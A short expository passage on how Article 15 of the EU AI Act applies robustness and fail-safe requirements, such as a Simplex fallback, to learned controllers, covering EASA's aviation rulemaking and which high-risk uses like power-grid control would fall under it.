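European law is less specific about methods. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which would include a Simplex fallback, as ways to achieve robustness, but it does not mention formal proof. In aviation, these requirements apply through changes to the existing safety law. EASA (2026) says it proposed detailed rules for this in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that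 a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

Outside aviation, the Act's high-risk category includes safety components in road traffic, electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. A learned controller that keeps a power grid stable could therefore fall under Article 15, while one that sets a film's bitrate almost certainly would not.
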